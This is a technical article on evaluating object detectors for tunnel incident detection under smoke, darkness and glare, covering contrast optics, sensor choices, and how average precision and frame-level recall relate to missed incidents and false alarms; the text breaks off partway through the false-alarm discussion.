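# Evaluating object detectors for safety-critical use in smoke, low light and other degraded visibility

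## What a detector reports, and how smoke, darkness and noise change its input

An object detector is a program that finds people, vehicles or other things in camera images. For each object it outputs a box, a class label such as "car" and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Some detectors work where a missed object can cost lives, and road tunnels are a well-documented case. Long or busy tunnels have had automatic incident detection (AID) for about thirty years. AID analyses camera or radar data and alerts an operator to stopped vehicles, fire, pedestrians and similar events. *Détection automatique d’incidents par analyse d’images en tunnel routier* (2025), a guide from CETU, the French government's centre for tunnel studies, explains in detail how it works.

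Engineers mostly develop and score detectors on clear images, but a tunnel operator needs them most when smoke, darkness, dirt or a faulty sensor has degraded the image. Ordinary optics explains much of the difference between clear and degraded images, and simple arithmetic is enough to estimate some of it.

### From the camera to the operator

Suppose a car breaks down in a tunnel, with smoke coming from under the bonnet. Light from the ceiling lamps reflects off the car, and some of it passes through the smoke to a fixed camera. The camera's sensor turns that light into a grid of numbers, called a frame, perhaps 25 times a second. An analyser, which may be inside the camera, in an equipment room in the tunnel or at the control centre, then processes the frames.

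Older video analysers, some still in use, contain no object detector in the strict sense. One type stores the fixed part of the scene and examines whatever changes. Another measures changes in brightness along lines drawn across the lanes. *Video Automatic Incident Detection (VAID)*, a page in the tunnel manual of the World Road Association (PIARC), describes the general method as comparing each frame with the one before. Drifting smoke causes problems for any such program because it changes a large part of the picture at once.

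Newer analysers use a neural network trained on labelled images. For each frame, the network proposes many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The program discards boxes that score below the confidence threshold and merges those that overlap enough to be treated as one object. The final output might be a single box labelled "car" with a score of 0.83. The network learned to produce this score from its training images. The share of boxes with that score that really contain a car may differ from 83%, and it is likely to change as image quality gets worse.

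A single frame cannot show that a car has stopped. A tracker links the detector's boxes from frame to frame, and a rule triggers an alarm once a box has stayed still for long enough, for example five seconds, or 125 frames at 25 frames per second. If smoke drifts across the car and the detector's confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 removes the box. The tracker can carry the position over a gap of a few frames, but after a longer gap the count restarts, and the alarm comes late or never. The same rule can also cause a false alarm, as in CETU's example of a shadow that the system reports as a stopped vehicle.

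The detection then goes to a server, which applies filters. For example, a filter may block a second alarm from the same camera within two minutes of the first. If the detection passes, the control room gets a sound and a visual signal, the camera's picture appears on a screen, and the server saves a video clip, typically from 30 seconds before the incident to two minutes after it. The operator checks whether the incident is real and, if so, starts the response, such as closing the tunnel or beginning the fire procedure. CETU warns that the moment of detection can differ considerably between the AID software and the operator's screen because the network and the supervision system add delays. Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, measures only the boxes in single images and doesn't cover these later steps.

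### Smoke as target, smoke as obstacle

With the broken-down car, the system has two different tasks. It must detect the smoke as a sign of fire, and it must detect the car and the people getting out of it when smoke obscures them.

For the first task, CETU asks the system to recognise a significant loss of contrast over a significant part of the image. Its 2015 guidance called this incident "appearance of smoke", but the current guide calls it "fire" because thermal cameras can now detect flames directly. For the second task, the same loss of contrast makes objects harder to detect. A thick black cloud that fills the frame is easy to detect but nearly impossible to see through, so a good result on smoke detection is no evidence that a system will find a person behind the smoke.

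How much the second task matters depends on timing. PIARC argues that serious vehicle fires normally develop after traffic has stopped, so the stopped-vehicle alarm should come before any alarm from smoke or heat detectors. If so, the detector has done its main job while the air is still clear. This argument is sound for the first car, but it does not cover the vehicles that drive up behind it or the people who leave their cars and walk into the smoke. Once the fire has started, these are what an operator most needs to locate.

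### How smoke and fog remove contrast

Smoke and fog do two things to light on its way to a camera. They take some of it out of the beam, by absorbing it or scattering it aside, and they scatter other light into the beam, which lays a veil over the picture. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) gives the standard model, which goes back to Koschmieder's law:

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−K d)

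Here J is the brightness of a point in clear air, I is its brightness in the picture, d is its distance, and A is the brightness of the scattered light. K is the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly the air removes light from a beam per metre. Papers on fog often write it as β, and fire engineers often write it as σ. The symbol t is the fraction of the original light that remains.

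Subtract A from both sides and the model becomes I − A = (J − A) t. The difference between an object and the veil behind it shrinks by the factor t, and so does the contrast, as *DMRVisNet* (2021), a paper on estimating visibility from images, derives in more detail:

C = C₀ exp(−K d)

C₀ is the contrast in clear air. For a car 30 metres away in smoke with K = 0.1 per metre, K d = 3 and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so 5% of the contrast remains. The International Commission on Illumination uses 5% as the limit at which a dark object stops being recognisable, which gives the rule of thumb that visibility is about 3 divided by K.

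A tunnel camera has to cover more than 30 metres. CETU puts the usual stretch at 60 to 100 metres on a straight road, and PIARC passes on a manufacturers' rule of at most twenty times the mounting height, which makes 100 metres for a camera 5 metres up. In the same smoke the remaining contrast looks like this:

| Distance | K d | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 | 37% |
| 30 m | 3 | 5% |
| 60 m | 6 | 0.25% |
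| 100 m | 10 | 0.005% |

An ordinary 8-bit picture has 256 brightness levels. At 60 metres, even a white van in front of a black wall would differ from its surroundings by less than one level. Lowering the confidence threshold does not help at that distance, because the picture contains almost no trace of the van for the network to detect. To keep 5% of the contrast at 100 metres, K would have to be below 0.03.

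Distant objects are harder to detect even in clear air, because they cover fewer pixels. CETU divides the image by height. The lower half shows the near part of the road, the next third shows the middle, and the top sixth shows the far end, where detection may already be weaker. CETU prefers to have the next camera cover that far end. But if cameras stand 60 metres apart, all face the same way and have a range of 30 metres in smoke, half the road is not covered. PIARC cites a common recommendation from sensor makers to point two sensors at the same area from opposite directions. This would close the gap but require more equipment.

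A K of 0.1 is high by the standards of weather. Fog officially means visibility below one kilometre, which corresponds to a K above about 0.003. The densest setting in *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, has a K of 0.06 and a visibility of 50 metres. The conversion between K and visibility is worth checking when comparing studies, because published values are sometimes inconsistent. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) states a visibility of 100 metres but uses a coefficient of 0.0375, which corresponds to 80 metres.

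The formula assumes even smoke, but in a real tunnel fire K varies along the line of sight, so one has to add up K times distance over each stretch. A plume 10 metres deep with K = 0.3 has the same effect as 30 metres of smoke with K = 0.1. Hot smoke also rises and collects near the ceiling, where the cameras hang.

The 5% limit is a convention for human vision, and other values are in use. Meteorologists also use 2%, and for signs in fire smoke the range is 1 to 5%, according to Cheung, Bielawski and colleagues, in *Reappraisal of Jin's visibility through fire smoke experiment*. With K = 0.1, lowering the limit from 5% to 1% increases the visible range from 30 metres to 46. An object detector's limit varies with its training, the size of the object in the image and the noise. The formula therefore describes what reaches the lens, but only a test can show whether the detector will find the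 object.

Then there is the light. WMO, the World Meteorological Organization, defines daytime visibility by a black object against the horizon sky, and a tunnel has no horizon sky. It has lamps, headlights and, later on, flames. Cheung and colleagues discuss a formula that the Japanese fire researcher Tadahisa Jin developed in the 1970s for illuminated signs:

V = (1/K) ln(π L / (δ α E))

V is the distance at which the sign disappears, L its brightness, E the surrounding light, δ the contrast limit and α the share of the extinction that comes from scattering. More surrounding light brightens the veil and shortens the range. With K = 0.1, doubling E shortens it by about 7 metres. Fire engineers usually simplify the formula to 3/K for signs that reflect light and 8/K for signs that emit it, which gives 30 and 80 metres in this example. By analogy, a car's tail lamps should stay visible well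 after its bodywork has disappeared. It is unclear whether a detector that learned the shape of whole cars would respond to two red dots.

### Darkness, glare and dirt

Light reaches a sensor as photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average during one exposure, the count varies from frame to frame by about the square root of N. The variation is 100 photons, or 1%, when N is 10,000, and 20 photons, or 5%, when N is 400. Darkness therefore raises the noise relative to the signal even in a perfect camera, and the electronics in real cameras add more noise. Turning up the gain brightens the picture but amplifies the noise along with the signal.

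Smoke reduces contrast, and darkness makes the remaining contrast harder to distinguish from noise. If a car keeps 5% of its contrast, that contrast is five times the noise in a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, but only equal to the noise in a pixel that collects 400. A large object can still be visible because the noise partly averages out over many pixels, but a distant object covers few pixels. Black smoke adds to the problem because it absorbs more light than it scatters, so it mainly darkens the image and adds little veil.

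A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects. A car at 80 km/h moves 89 centimetres in 1/25 of a second but only 4 in 1/500. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 6 centimetres in the longer exposure. The stopped car does not blur unless the camera shakes, as happens near ventilation fans. So a camera with long exposures can give a decent picture of the stopped car and a poor one of the traffic approaching it.

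Most tunnels have permanent lighting, so uneven or rapidly changing light causes trouble more often than darkness does. CETU lists sunlight entering at the portals, switches between lighting levels, alternating bright and dark patches along the road, and lamps too weak to make an object stand out from its background. It wants the lighting controls to signal each switch to the AID system so that the analyser can adapt at once. It also advises against using the portal cameras to detect smoke or fallen objects where this can be avoided.

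Glare at a tunnel portal lowers contrast much as fog does, by adding stray light to dark and bright areas alike, but the loss does not grow with distance. *Analysis of tunnel lighting based on visual performance and visual comfort* (2019), which deals with drivers, traces the glare to the sky and road around the entrance and to scatter in the air and the windscreen. For a camera, the window of its housing takes the windscreen's place. Automatic exposure can make the problem worse because the camera reduces its exposure to suit the bright opening, which leaves the image of the tunnel's interior with few photons and a lot of noise.

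Dirt on the housing window has a similar effect. It is too close to the lens to come into focus, so it usually blurs and dims part of the picture rather than appearing as a spot. It also spreads the glow of every headlamp that shines on it. Rain, reflections on a wet road and tall lorries that hide smaller vehicles cause further losses.

Some AID systems check the quality of their own pictures and raise a technical alarm when it is too poor for detection, for example because of a dirty window or a loose lens. This check is useful because a detector given a bad picture normally returns fewer boxes rather than an error, and a frame without boxes is also the correct output for an empty road.

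### Other wavelengths, and sensors with their own signal

How strongly a particle scatters or absorbs radiation depends on its size relative to the wavelength. Most smoke particles from a fire are less than a micrometre across, while fog droplets range from a few micrometres to a few tens. Both strongly weaken visible light, which has a wavelength of roughly half a micrometre. Longer waves pass through fine smoke more easily, but they pass through fog little better than visible light does unless their wavelength is clearly larger than the droplet size.

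| Sensor | Wavelength | Source of the radiation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | 0.38–0.78 µm | Lamps, daylight, headlights | Loses contrast in smoke and in fog |
| Near-infrared camera | 0.7–1.5 µm | Usually an infrared lamp near the camera | The lamp also lights up the smoke |
| Short-wave infrared camera | From about 1.5 µm | Reflected light | Some gain in fine smoke, little in fog |
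| Thermal camera | 7.5–14 µm | The objects themselves | No contrast between equal temperatures |
| Lidar | Often 0.9 or 1.5 µm | Its own laser pulses | Light crosses the smoke twice |
| Radar | About 4 mm at 77 GHz | Its own radio waves | Coarse picture |

A near-infrared camera has similar optics to an ordinary camera and is mainly useful for seeing in the dark, with a lamp that drivers do not notice. In smoke the lamp reduces visibility, for the same reason that full-beam headlights do in fog. Tunnel AID does not currently use such cameras, though CETU can imagine them in unlit tunnels where the owner wants to detect pedestrians. Short-wave infrared cameras use longer wavelengths, but they still depend on reflected light, and a fog droplet is still several times larger than those wavelengths.

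Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that objects give off, so they need no lamp. Radiation at 10 micrometres has about 18 times the wavelength of green light. Absorption by fine soot is roughly inversely proportional to wavelength, and scattering falls faster as wavelength increases. As a rough estimate, smoke with K = 0.1 for visible light has a K of about 0.006 or less for a thermal camera, and more than half of the contrast would remain over 100 metres. The estimate fails for fog with droplets as large as the wavelength. CETU lists low sensitivity to fog as an advantage of thermal cameras, which is more plausible for thin fog than for thick fog.

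A thermal camera needs a difference in temperature between an object and its background. A car that has just stopped has a warm engine, exhaust and tyres, and a person is usually warmer than a tunnel wall. A crate that has fallen off a lorry may be the same temperature as the road, and then it hardly appears in the image, even in clear air. A fire can also heat the walls to the temperature of skin and clothing, which makes a person blend in. If the walls get hotter still, the person appears dark against a bright wall.

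Cold smoke is difficult for the same reason. A lorry with a failed turbocharger can put out dense smoke at little more than air temperature, which blocks an ordinary camera's view but barely appears in a thermal image. A thermal camera is therefore useful for seeing through such smoke but not for detecting it. Hot smoke glows in a thermal image, and when it passes close to the lens, it can hide everything behind it.

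Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing the echoes. Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka (2023), in *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel*, point out that this signal crosses the smoke twice, whereas light or heat from the object crosses it once. If K were 0.1 at the laser's wavelength, an object at 30 metres would return exp(−6), or 0.25%, of what it returns in clear air. A scanner that records several echoes per pulse can partly overcome this problem, because the smoke's echo arrives before the object's and the scanner can separate the two if the object's echo is strong enough to register. *FogDrive* adds that in dense fog, scatter close to the sensor increases and the usable range falls sharply.

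Radar signals also travel out and back, but a wavelength of 4 millimetres is thousands of times the size of a smoke particle, so smoke hardly affects them. Measurements in real smoke help show how far this holds in practice. Radar measures distance and speed towards or away from the sensor fairly precisely, but shape and direction much less well. A stopped car is particularly hard to detect because it has zero speed, like the tunnel wall, the signs and the emergency doors. To pick it out, the system has to identify which echoes come from the empty tunnel.

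None of these sensors replaces the visible-light camera when an operator has to confirm an alarm. CETU considers thermal cameras unsuitable for watching traffic or for checking an incident by eye, and a radar's output is even less like a picture. In the smoky tunnel, a thermal camera or a radar may well raise the alarm for the stopped car, but the operator who has to confirm it sees only a grey screen.

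## Benchmark scores on labelled images

Most published evidence about object detectors consists of benchmark scores. People draw a box around each relevant object in a set of images, the detector draws its own boxes on the same images, and a scoring program compares the two sets. The result is usually one number, the mean average precision (mAP). For a tunnel fire detector, an mAP of 85% does not mean that the system finds 85% of fires or that 85% of its alarms are real.

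### From boxes to average precision

The program first determines which predicted boxes are correct, using the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the two boxes together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.6. The most common rule counts a box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5, so this box is correct if the detector labelled it as a person.

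Small objects leave less room for error. For the same person, a box shifted by 3 pixels would have an IoU of 0.86. For a distant person 8 pixels wide and 20 high, the same shift would reduce the IoU to 0.45, and the person would count as missed even though an operator could easily see whom the box was meant for.

The program goes through the boxes from the highest confidence to the lowest and pairs each one with a true box that no earlier box has taken. A second box on the same person therefore counts as false. After every box it works out the precision and recall so far. Here is a test set with four people, for which the detector has returned five boxes:

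| Box | Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | Correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | False | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.55 | False | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it. False boxes make the curve dip, so the program first smooths it. At each level of recall it takes the highest precision that the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. Nguyen, Tran-Le and colleagues (2025), who tested detectors on traffic images in *Towards safer roads*, write this as:

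AP = Σ (rₙ₊₁ − rₙ) p(rₙ₊₁)

Here the r values are the successive levels of recall and p is the smoothed precision. In the example, each person adds 0.25 to the recall:

AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6875

The last term is zero because the detector never finds the fourth person. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (2017) describes an older method that averages the smoothed precision at eleven fixed levels of recall from 0 to 1. This method gives (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.75)/11, or 0.682.

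The mAP is the mean of the APs across classes, and each class has the same weight however many objects it contains. A two-class detector with an AP of 0.9 for cars and 0.3 for pedestrians has an mAP of 0.6, even if the test images show twenty cars for every pedestrian. The AP of each class is more useful than the mean for evaluating a detector that will be used in a tunnel.

AP also depends on the required IoU. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), a paper on the weaknesses of AP, contrasts two well-known benchmarks, PASCAL VOC, which uses an IoU of 0.5, and COCO, which averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, spaced 0.05 apart. Papers usually call the results mAP50 and mAP50-95. Suppose the three correct boxes in the example have IoUs of 0.92, 0.82 and 0.62. The AP is 0.6875 at the three lowest thresholds, 0.5 at the next four, 0.25 at the next two and 0 at 0.95. The same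 boxes therefore score 0.6875 at an IoU of 0.5 but 0.456 when averaged over all ten thresholds.

Published scores differ just as widely for this reason. *Dark-ISP* (2025) presents a detector that works on unprocessed sensor data from dark scenes. The detector scores 70.4% in VOC style on LOD, a set of 2,230 images from one Canon camera, and 31.5% in COCO style on one part of NOD, a set from a Sony and a Nikon camera. The NOD score would be 53.4% at an IoU of 0.5, so the scoring rule accounts for more than half of the apparent gap between the two sets.

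### AP depends only on the order of the confidences

The example used the confidences only to sort the boxes, which complicates testing a detector in smoke.

Suppose smoke changes the confidences in a test set without changing their order, for example by halving them all. The program then pairs the boxes in the same order, and the same boxes count as correct. For every k, the first k boxes include the same number of correct and false ones as before. Precision and recall are therefore the same at every step, and so is the area under the curve.

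Halving the confidences in the example gives 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.275. The AP is still 0.6875, but a system with a confidence threshold of 0.5, which found three of the four people in clear air, now finds none of them.

*Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) makes the same point about changes within a class and adds that real-world use requires calibrated scores, so that, for example, 70% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) gives an example in which a confidence threshold of 0.55 yields a precision of 50% with the original scores and 70% after perfect calibration. Evaluators cannot choose a threshold from AP alone.

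The proof has conditions that real smoke rarely meets exactly. Smoke also removes boxes, moves their edges and changes their order, all of which affect AP. The proof also requires the change in confidence scores to be the same across the whole test set. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) reports that a correction raised the scores of small objects without changing their order among themselves, but lowered AP from 0.500 to 0.476 when small and large objects were ranked together. A loss of confidence in smoke can therefore change AP on a test set that mixes clear and smoky images, even if it would not on an entirely smoky set.

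Some scoring programs also discard low-confidence boxes before computing AP. Nguyen and colleagues drop every box with a confidence below 0.25. In the example, all five boxes remain when their confidences are halved, but if smoke divided the confidences by four, none would remain and AP would fall to zero. Two laboratories could therefore report 0.6875 and 0 for the same detector on the same images, depending on whether they apply the cutoff.

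The confidence threshold has a large effect even without smoke. In a street scene in *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a model from the widely used YOLO family missed two people in the middle of the road and two more on the pavement at a threshold of 80%. *Dim-ObjectDet* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested modified YOLO models on images of smoke for use in bank data centres. The best model had an mAP50 of 0.899 on these images, but in one dim picture with a small target, its box had a value of only 0.39. The paper calls this value accuracy, but it is evidently the confidence, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove the box.

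### Low-light photographs

Papers on detection in the dark often use two public image sets. ExDark consists of 7,363 real low-light photographs with 12 classes of object. Five of the classes are common in road traffic (bicycles, buses, cars, motorbikes and people), and the rest include cats, cups and tables. DarkFace has 6,000 photographs taken at night in streets and parks, on bridges and around teaching buildings. Its only class is the human face, so a person walking away from the camera has no label.

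*AMIEOD* (2026) and *PIEDet* (2026) both present new methods for such images, and their scores can stand next to those of Li and colleagues. The baseline in this table is an ordinary YOLO model that the same team trained for comparison:

| Set | Source | Training / test images | Baseline mAP50 | New method mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark | *AMIEOD* | 5,896 / 1,467 | 76.5% | 82.1% |
| ExDark | *PIEDet* | 5,896 / 1,467 | 64.4% | 69.1% |
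| ExDark | Li and colleagues | 5,891 / 1,472 | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| DarkFace | *AMIEOD* | 5,400 / 600 | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| DarkFace | Li and colleagues | 4,800 / 1,200 | 47.3% | 49.2% |

The differences between teams are larger than the improvements that any of them reports. The highest baseline on ExDark is 76.5%, for YOLOv3, a model from 2018, while the much newer YOLOv8 scores 64.4%. YOLA, an existing method, scores 78.4% in *AMIEOD* but 21.5 points lower on the same photographs in *PIEDet* (56.9%), where the team rebuilt it on another base detector and trained it from scratch. Training, base detector and image size all differ, so the table does not show that AMIEOD is 13 points better than PIEDet.

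The split into training and test images varies too. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) describes 5,890 training and 1,473 test images as the standard split, but *FRBNet* (2025) uses 3,000 and 1,800. PIEDet's split is random. Li and colleagues have no separate test set, only what they call a validation set. They compared ten variants of a model on the DarkFace validation images, chose one, and reported its score on the same images. This tends to inflate the chosen variant's score, because part of its lead may be due to chance on those images.

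*CWNet* (2025) claims better detection on DarkFace based on a visual comparison on 200 randomly chosen images, which can illustrate the method but hardly measures its detection accuracy.

Results by object size, recall and box accuracy are more informative than the headline scores. On ExDark, PIEDet has an mAP50-95 of 49.2% for large objects and 11.7% for small ones. The score for small objects is more relevant to tunnel cameras, because most of the road in their view is far away. On DarkFace, AMIEOD has a recall of 58.1% at a precision of 80.0%, so it misses about four in ten labelled faces. The boxes are also less exact in the dark. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports that the DarkFace scores of all the methods it compares fall substantially when the required IoU rises to 0.7.

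Brightening the images before detection does not help much. In *AMIEOD*, four standard brightening programs change the baseline score by between −0.8 and +0.6 points. In *PIEDet*, KinD, one of those four programs, lowers the baseline score from 64.4% to 58.7%. Brightening adds no information and may introduce artefacts.

The labels can also be wrong, because people make them by looking at dark images. *AMIEOD* shows cases in which the detector found a real object that had no label, so the scoring program counted the correct box as a false positive. If the annotator and the detector both miss a person, the detector's score does not fall. This error is worse for safety and harder to notice.

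M3FD, a set of paired visible and infrared images, gives an idea of how much a detector's score can fall when the labels include objects that are hard to see. Each pair shares one set of labels, which includes people who stand out only in the infrared image. The YOLOv3 baseline in *AMIEOD*, which uses only the visible images, has an AP of 94.2% for cars but 80.6% for people, and *AMIEOD* attributes the difference mainly to these nearly invisible pedestrians. For images of smoke, labels from a second sensor or from a clear picture of the same scene would be a fairer test than labels drawn on the smoky picture.

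### Scoring clear and dark images separately

ExDark has no bright version of its photographs, so its scores cannot show how much a detector loses in the dark. That takes the same detector and two scores. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) provides them for drone pictures of damaged bridges, with matching images in normal and low light. Four of its detectors are YOLO models, where "m" stands for a medium-sized version and "n" for a very small one:

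| Detector | mAP50, normal light | mAP50, low light |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11m | 0.772 | 0.310 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.671 | 0.279 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.572 | 0.327 |
| YOLOv11n | 0.549 | 0.276 |

YOLOv11m loses 60% of its score in low light. The best brightening method in the comparison raises the score to 0.492. This is a much larger gain than on ExDark, but the result is still far below the score in normal light. YOLOv8n ranks third of the four models in normal light and first in low light, while the best model in normal light drops to second. The images show cracks and similar damage on bridges rather than cars, and the differences in low light are small, so the exact order may not carry over to tunnels. Still, the change in order is a good reason not to infer a ranking in smoke from a ranking in clear air.

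A single score for a mixed test set hides such losses. The data-centre set of Li and colleagues contains both normal and dim images, and the score of 0.899 covers both. If, for example, a test set has 90% of its objects in clear images and 10% in smoky ones, a detector that finds 95% of the objects in the clear images but only 30% of those in the smoky images has an overall recall of 88.5%.

Benchmark scores are most useful for choosing between models, and only if one team trained and tested them all in the same way on images like those the detector will have to process. Even then, a method's advantage may shrink when it is applied to a newer detector. In *AMIEOD*, the new method adds 5.6 points to YOLOv3 on ExDark but only 0.5 to the newer YOLOv7. The score is also a poor guide to how the chosen model will perform at a fixed threshold on a particular camera, and it doesn't show how missed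 detections are spread over time. A recall of 80% may mean that the detector misses each stopped car in every fifth frame, which a tracker can bridge, or that it never detects one car in five.

### Fire and smoke in tunnels

Public data for tunnels is much scarcer. *Early Fire and Smoke Detection Using Deep Learning* (2025), a review, notes that most public fire sets have fewer than 10,000 samples and lack images taken at night or in fog. Teams that work on tunnels therefore build their own sets. Three examples from 2025 all treat smoke as the object to detect, and none measures whether a detector finds a person or car behind it.

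*Intelligent Monitoring of Tunnel Fire Smoke Based on Improved YOLOX* (Li, Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an mAP of 85.0% for flames and smoke, against 83.2% for standard YOLOX. The dataset has about 4,600 images, mostly from the internet, and many show bright daylight scenes, which the team darkened for training to resemble a tunnel. The paper gives neither the sizes of the training and test sets nor the IoU threshold. IoU is a doubtful measure for smoke because a plume has no sharp edge, so two careful annotators may draw quite different boxes around it. The team also notes that most of the images show smoke after a fire has broken out, so the detector remains weak on the thin smoke of an early fire, when an alarm would be most useful.

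The other two examples come from a group at Gachon University in South Korea. Their programs classify whole images as fire or no fire without drawing boxes, so their accuracy figures are not comparable with an mAP. The program in *Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Fire Classification in Tunnels* (2025) classified 96.5% of the test images correctly. It recognised 97.2% of the images that showed fire (its recall), and 95.7% of the images it reported as fire really showed one (its precision). The paper describes its 10,000 images as "wildfire images from the internet and YouTube" and elsewhere as fires in road tunnels. These descriptions seem incompatible, and if the first is right, the score is weak evidence of how well the program would work in a tunnel.

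*Lightweight Fire Detection in Tunnel Environments* (Muksimova, Umirzakova and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,750 images, a third each of fire, smoke and neither. Only 40% are real, and the rest come from controlled fires, computer simulations and altered copies of other images. The paper reports an accuracy of 92%, or 88% in dense smoke, with a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%. The separate figure for dense smoke is useful. However, the overall figures also appear in a table captioned "Performance metrics of training dataset", so the detector may have been tested on images used to train it. If two thirds of the test images showed fire or smoke, as in the full dataset, this precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 86% rather than 92%, so either the test images had a different mix or the figures were calculated in some other way.

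#### Near-identical frames in training and test data

Scores can also mislead when the images come from videos, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. If a team randomly assigns 80% of the frames from a 25-frame-per-second video to training and 20% to testing, about 96% of the test frames (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) will have at least one neighbour in the training set, taken 0.04 seconds earlier or later. The network can then score well by remembering the particular fire and tunnel in the video, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform in another fire.

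The remedy is to keep all frames from one video, or better, all videos from one tunnel, on the same side of the split. None of the three papers reports doing this. Altered copies cause the same problem if a rotated version of a training image ends up in the test set. Leakage is therefore possible in all three cases but not proven in any. The risk is lower for ExDark to the extent that its photographs are unrelated.

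The number of independent fires in the test data would be more informative than the number of images, but the papers do not report it. A thousand frames of one burning lorry show only one kind of smoke under one set of lamps.

#### Ordinary traffic

Testing whether a program raises false alarms in normal traffic requires images without fire. A benchmark usually has few of these compared with a tunnel camera, whose footage almost never shows a fire. The review lists sunlight, headlights, fog and steam among the things models mistake for fire, and *Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Fire Classification in Tunnels* adds reflections from metal and wet surfaces. Headlights and reflections are present in a busy tunnel all day.

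The published accuracy, precision and recall for that model imply that roughly 49% of the test images show fire and that the model wrongly reports fire in about 4% of the others. The number of false alarms per day determines whether operators can work with a system. In a tunnel, where fires are rare, a false alarm in one of every 25 images would overwhelm the operator unless later filters removed nearly all of them, even though the same rate looks acceptable in a test where about half the images show fire.

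*Intelligent Monitoring of Tunnel Fire Smoke Based on Improved YOLOX* also reports a small trial outside the image set. The team released dry-ice vapour in place of smoke at a Nanjing metro construction site and recorded 1,080 frames. The detector found the vapour in about 370 of the roughly 400 frames that showed it, or 93%. At 25 frames per second, those 400 frames last 16 seconds. The trial shows that the detector can respond to white vapour in a poorly lit tunnel, but the vapour is cold and disperses quickly, and the team notes that it cannot imitate the black smoke of a real fire. The paper does not report how many of the other 680 or so frames produced false detections.

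## From scores per image to missed incidents and false alarms

Benchmarks count boxes in single images, but a tunnel owner wants to know how many incidents the system will miss, how late its alarms will come and how many of them will be false. The answers also depend on the confidence threshold, the rule that turns detections into an alarm, how long the detector's errors last, and how rare real incidents are. A good system and a useless one can therefore have the same score per frame.

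### Eight hits in ten frames

Suppose a system raises a pedestrian alarm when the detector finds a person in at least 8 of 10 successive frames, which last 0.4 seconds at 25 frames per second. In clear air, at the chosen confidence threshold, the detector finds the person in 90% of frames. If an error in one frame says nothing about the next, the chance of an alarm in one window of ten frames follows the binomial formula:

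P = Σ C(10, k) rᵏ (1 − r)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 8, 9 and 10

Here r is the recall per frame and C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k frames out of ten. For r = 0.9, the three terms are 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, which add up to a 93% chance of an alarm. If smoke lowers r to 0.6, the terms fall to 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, and the chance of an alarm falls to 17%. A one-third drop in recall per frame therefore cuts the chance of an alarm by more than four fifths.

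Real errors are rarely independent. Someone standing still behind a plume looks almost the same 0.04 seconds later, so the detector will probably repeat its mistake. In the extreme case, it finds a given person in all ten frames or in none. The chance of an alarm then equals the recall per frame, so it falls only from 90% to 60%.

Persistent errors are the milder problem only within a single 0.4-second window, and people usually stay in view for longer. If errors are independent, each new window gives the system another chance to detect the person. A system that checks consecutive blocks of ten frames would raise the alarm within ten seconds in 99% of cases even at r = 0.6, and the smoke would delay it by about two seconds on average. If errors are fully persistent, the system never finds 40% of the people, however long they stay in view.

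Most real cases lie in between. A frame recall of 0.6 might be the average of people near the camera, whom the detector finds in 90% of frames, and an equal number of distant people, whom it finds in 30%:

| Frame recall and type of error | Alarm in one window | Alarm within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, independent | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.6, independent | 17% | 99% |
| 0.9, fully persistent | 90% | 90% |
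| 0.6, fully persistent | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6, half at 0.9 and half at 0.3 | 47% | 52% |

Three of these rows have the same frame recall, but their detection rates after ten seconds range from 52% to 99%. A tester cannot tell which row applies from single photographs such as those in ExDark. The tester needs video with labels that identify each person across frames, so that they can count people instead of frames. They can also check how long the gaps in detection last. With independent errors and r = 0.6, a run of missed frames lasts 1.7 frames on average, so if the runs in a test video last fifty frames, the binomial formula does not apply.

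### False detections that last

The same assumption does more harm when someone uses it to predict false alarms. Suppose the detector reports a person in 5% of the frames of an empty road. If these errors were independent, the chance of eight or more errors in a block of ten frames would be about 1.6 in a billion. A camera records 216,000 such blocks a day, so the system would give about one false alarm every eight years.

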